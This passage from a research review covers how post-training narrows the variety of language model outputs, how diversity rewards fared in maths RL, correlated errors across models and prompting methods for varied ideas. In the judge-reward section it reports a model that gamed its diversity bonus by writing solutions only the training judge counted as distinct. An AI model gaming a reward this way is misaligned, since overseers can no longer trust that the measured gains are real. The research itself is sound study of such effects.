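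Something similar happened with real models. Shypula and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that had also learned from preferences or rewards ("preference-tuned" models). They ran the same comparison on 100 story prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality of the stories and their overlap in concept and theme. The table gives the standardised gaps, and a positive number means that the preference-tuned models scored higher:

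| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference tuning made wording less varied in programs but more varied in stories. Without adjusting for quality, content became less varied in both, as measured by embeddings for programs and by the judge for stories. The quality-adjusted score rose because quality improved so much. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the others, with a gap of −1.31.

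The adjusted score also depends on how it weighs quality. For stories, each pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the dissimilarity. If both ratings rise from 0.5 to 0.8 while dissimilarity falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.15 to 0.26. For programs, the pairwise formula that Shypula and colleagues adopted counts a valid program and a broken one as different. Sixteen copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52 (256 of 496 pairs), though a user would get only one idea from them. Part of the gain for programs may reflect a changed mix of working and broken code.

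### Many simulated people or one noisy one

Varied answers can also come from chance. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tests whether a model that simulates many people gives them different ideas or just draws repeatedly from one set of associations. It compares five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters each. One model in each pair had "alignment" training, which rewards answers that people or other models prefer. The simulated people differed in the text before the question (a persona, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a scrambled sentence) or in the sampling temperature.

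In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice. If a group shares one set of associations, two people's answers should differ about as much as one person's two answers do. Real people's answers differed more between people than between one person's two attempts, and they scored 15.82 on a measure of this gap. No model matched that score. In a regression, alignment training lowered the score by 0.495, about 3% of the human figure if the coefficient is in the same units as the score.

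The score, at least as the paper prints it, can't distinguish a group split into two consistent camps from a group answering at random, because it takes the absolute gap for each person before averaging. Suppose red and blue are 100 units apart, and half of a group always answers red while the other half always answers blue. Each person's two answers differ by 0 and the average difference across the group is 50, so every gap is 50. If everyone instead picks red or blue at random, each person's two answers differ by 0 or 100, and every gap is still 50. This may be why unrelated and scrambled sentences raised the models' diversity scores more than personas did.

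The second task, which separates the two cases better, used questions about ten animals and ten American politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering program estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. For real people this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored well below these figures, and in general they did not score higher for politicians. Alignment training lowered the probability by 0.079 on average. Simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people did, but the program found few distinct concepts behind the disagreement, so most of it was noise. The models were small, and Murthy and colleagues dropped one or two from each task for giving too many invalid answers.

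### The stage at which variety disappears

Post-training has several stages, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each one. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from every stage, and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The versions followed three routes from the same base model:

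- "Think" learned from about 2.3 million answers by two other models, then had direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning.
- "Instruct" started from the Think model after its first stage, learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then had the same two later stages.
- "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The changes in average pairwise distance, as a percentage of the base model's, were:

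| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early collapse to its training answers, which came from only two teachers. The comparison does not test this cleanly, because Instruct began as a collapsed Think model and regained some variety in retraining. RL-Zero kept its variety but performed much worse, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school word problems, against 93% for Think.

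Here too, wording became more diverse while content became less so. On story prompts, a length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. However, a judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the base model's spread may have come from poor stories.

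For tasks with checkable answers, the share of the loss of diversity that remained among correct answers alone was 83% for instructions with strict format rules, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. In that last case, training removed mostly wrong answers, so the loss did little harm.

The Think models reason in writing before they answer, which might itself narrow the answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 32 percentage points on the hardest tasks, but the variety of the answers hardly changed, so the narrowing is in the trained model.

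### Rewarding variety in maths solutions

Some developers try to prevent this loss by adding a reward for diversity. Whether the reward works depends on what it measures. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, using the maths judge they had checked against human labels. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on competition problems, with rewards for correct answers.

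Their measure is expected coverage, the number of distinct approaches that a set of 16 correct solutions contains on average. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, had the judge sort the correct ones by approach, and computed

coverage = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

Here M is the number of correct solutions, nᵢ is the number that use approach i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a random set of 16 misses approach i. Suppose that 30 of 32 correct solutions use one approach and 2 use another. Every set of 16 contains the common approach, and a random set misses the rare one with probability (16/32) × (15/31) = 0.24, so coverage is 1 + 0.76 = 1.76. If each approach had 16 solutions, coverage would be almost exactly 2.

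The results for the model with 3 billion parameters were:

| Training reward | Accuracy on olympiad problems | Coverage | Coverage, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.302 | not applicable |
| Correct answers | 27.8% | 1.786 | 1.707 |
| Correct answers and embedding diversity | 26.5% | 1.853 | 1.690 |
| Correct answers and wording diversity | 28.2% | 1.519 | 1.613 |
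| Correct answers and equation diversity | 29.3% | 1.884 | 1.753 |

Every kind of training reduced coverage, and none of the diversity rewards clearly prevented it. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.09 to 0.14, so the differences among the four rewards could be chance, but the drop from the base model is too large for that. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the base model at 2.129 and all four trained models between 1.71 and 1.79. Coverage was measured on 150 problems that every version, including the base model, solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so the finding may not hold for harder problems.

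The rewards did raise the quantities they measured. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, wording diversity rose, and Lee and colleagues traced the increase to its sources. Average wording diversity is

α × d(same) + (1 − α) × d(different)

where α is the share of pairs that use the same approach, and d(same) and d(different) are the average wording distances for the two kinds of pair. Suppose that α goes from 0.7 to 0.8, d(same) from 0.50 to 0.62 and d(different) from 0.70 to 0.71. The average rises from 0.56 to 0.64, although fewer pairs differ in approach. In the real data, 80.6% of the gain came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach. The model had learned to phrase one strategy in more ways.

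Before reinforcement learning begins, *PRISM* (2026) teaches a model to produce different correct answers on demand. It reports that this preserves diversity during later training in maths and code.

### Using a judge as the reward

If wording is the wrong target, training can reward distinct approaches directly. Lee and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge during training because a commercial one would have cost too much. The model in training wrote eight solutions per problem, the judge grouped the correct ones by approach, and each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct solutions that share one approach receive 8/√8 = 2.83 in total, while two groups of four receive 4, so using more approaches raises the total bonus.

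Coverage still fell, by 18% (from 2.031 to 1.657) when measured with the judge used in training, and by 38% (from 2.302 to 1.426) when measured with GPT-5.2, which took no part in training. That final GPT-5.2 score is well below the 1.786 from training for correct answers alone, and two other versions of the bonus gave similar results (1.499 and 1.492). Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge would count as different.

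The bonus also had little effect on coverage as measured by the training judge. Coverage was 1.702 after training for correct answers alone, and 1.657, 1.708 and 1.786 with the three versions of the bonus. The experiment used one small model and apparently one run per version, so a better judge or a larger model might give better results. But rewards of this kind encourage borderline pairs of solutions, and the judges had been least reliable on those pairs.

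### More approaches, more gain from sampling

So far, these studies treat diversity as an end in itself. Lee and colleagues also tested whether it has a practical benefit. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent answer. They took problems with several workable approaches, wrote a plan for each approach with GPT-5.2, and told three models which plan to follow. They then formed sets of equal size that covered one, two or four plans. A single solution is equally likely to be right in each kind of set, so any difference in the result comes from the mix of approaches. With 16 solutions per problem, majority voting solved these shares of the problems:

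| Model | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |

Solutions that follow the same plan tend to fail together. In an extreme case, each plan has an independent 50% chance of suiting the model, and its solutions are all right if it does and all wrong if it doesn't. Four solutions from one plan then include a right answer 50% of the time, compared with 94% (1 − 0.5⁴) for four solutions from different plans.

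The benefit shrinks under more realistic conditions. When GPT-4o mini had to think of its own plans, going from one approach to four raised its accuracy by 2.4 points instead of 6.4. Lee and colleagues also trained a model to look for several approaches to each problem. The model gained 11.7 points over a control on problems whose other approaches it could carry out. On 30 problems whose other approaches it could not carry out, it gained only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

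Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern without controlling the approaches. Two versions of Olmo 3 each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice the embedding diversity among its correct answers gained 15% from majority voting, compared with 7% for the other. On questions that test common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

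### Compressed text and shared mistakes

Voting among different models has the same weakness if the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would share mistakes by comparing what they write in ordinary chats. The method has four steps:

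1. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts.
2. A compression program measured the size of two models' responses separately and together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes and C(xy) is the size of the two joined, the distance is (C(xy) − the smaller size) / the larger size. Responses of 300 and 400 bytes that take 520 bytes together have a distance of (520 − 300)/400 = 0.55.
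3. They shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times and computed the distance again. Shuffling keeps the length and the mix of letters but destroys the order.
4. They used the shuffled distance to predict the real one and kept the remainder, which reflects only how the text is ordered.

The 38 models then took ten benchmarks with fixed answers. Pairs of models that wrote more diverse text gave the same wrong answer less often. With embedding distance and accuracy held constant, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. This is a weak link, explaining about 5% of the remaining variance in the ranks. The correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when Tieman and Markou used two better embedding models to control for distance, but it stayed between −0.25 and −0.28 for a version of the score that removes each model's own average.

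Embedding distance did not predict fewer shared mistakes. Its correlation with shared mistakes was −0.019 after controlling for accuracy, and +0.160 after also controlling for the compression score.

A weak link can still be useful for choosing models. Tieman and Markou scored every possible committee of five models and picked the 200 with the most diverse text. By majority vote, these committees gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for committees of equal ability.

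The score does not count ideas, despite its success. A compression program finds repeated strings of characters, so it does not detect when two models make the same point in different words. Tieman and Markou suspect that models have converged because they share training data and methods and may learn from one another's output. This common history could produce both shared phrases and shared mistakes, which would let a measure of wording predict errors even if it reveals little about the range of ideas.

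### Spreading out parallel answers

People who use a model can't retrain it, but they can change what each parallel request asks for. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, compared several ways of doing this with three models and 12 prompts for stories, object uses and slogans. Each method produced 150 ideas per prompt. They measured the gain in average pairwise distance over independent requests for something novel and appropriate:

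| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an idea that stands out from other likely responses | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| First plan five broad directions, then ask for 30 ideas in each that stand out | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Write a first batch, then rewrite each idea to differ from others in it | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Planning uses far fewer tokens than rewriting. For GPT-5.4, planning used 1.6 times as many tokens as independent requests, and the best rewriting method used 3.7 times as many. Automatic quality scores didn't drop. Planning probably works because models repeat themselves less within a single list, and because each later request then has its own prompt, as with personas.

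Average pairwise distance can make answers from planned directions look more diverse than they are. Suppose each of the five directions produced one idea 30 times, and ideas from different directions were 0.5 apart. About 81% of the pairs would come from different directions, so the average distance would be 0.40, even though the 150 answers contained only five ideas. The average distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour would be 0. Ibrahim and colleagues also computed this nearest-neighbour distance, and rewriting did best on it. All their diversity measures rely on embeddings, and when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts, embedding-based diversity rose far more than the number of common ideas.

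Researchers have tested other methods more directly, on questions whose valid answers they can list in advance. *SimpleStrat* (2024), which inspired the planned directions, has the model divide the possible answers into groups before it samples from them. The paper measured coverage (the share of the valid answers that appeared) and how evenly open models spread their answers. Verbalized sampling asks for several answers at once with a probability for each. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combined it with a method that restores some of a model's layers to their state before post-training, and found that the restored models gave the most diverse answers under the same prompt while staying accurate. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for all the answers did about as well as verbalized sampling or better. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the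 valid answers when asked for all of them and 87.2% when the prompt also used verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.
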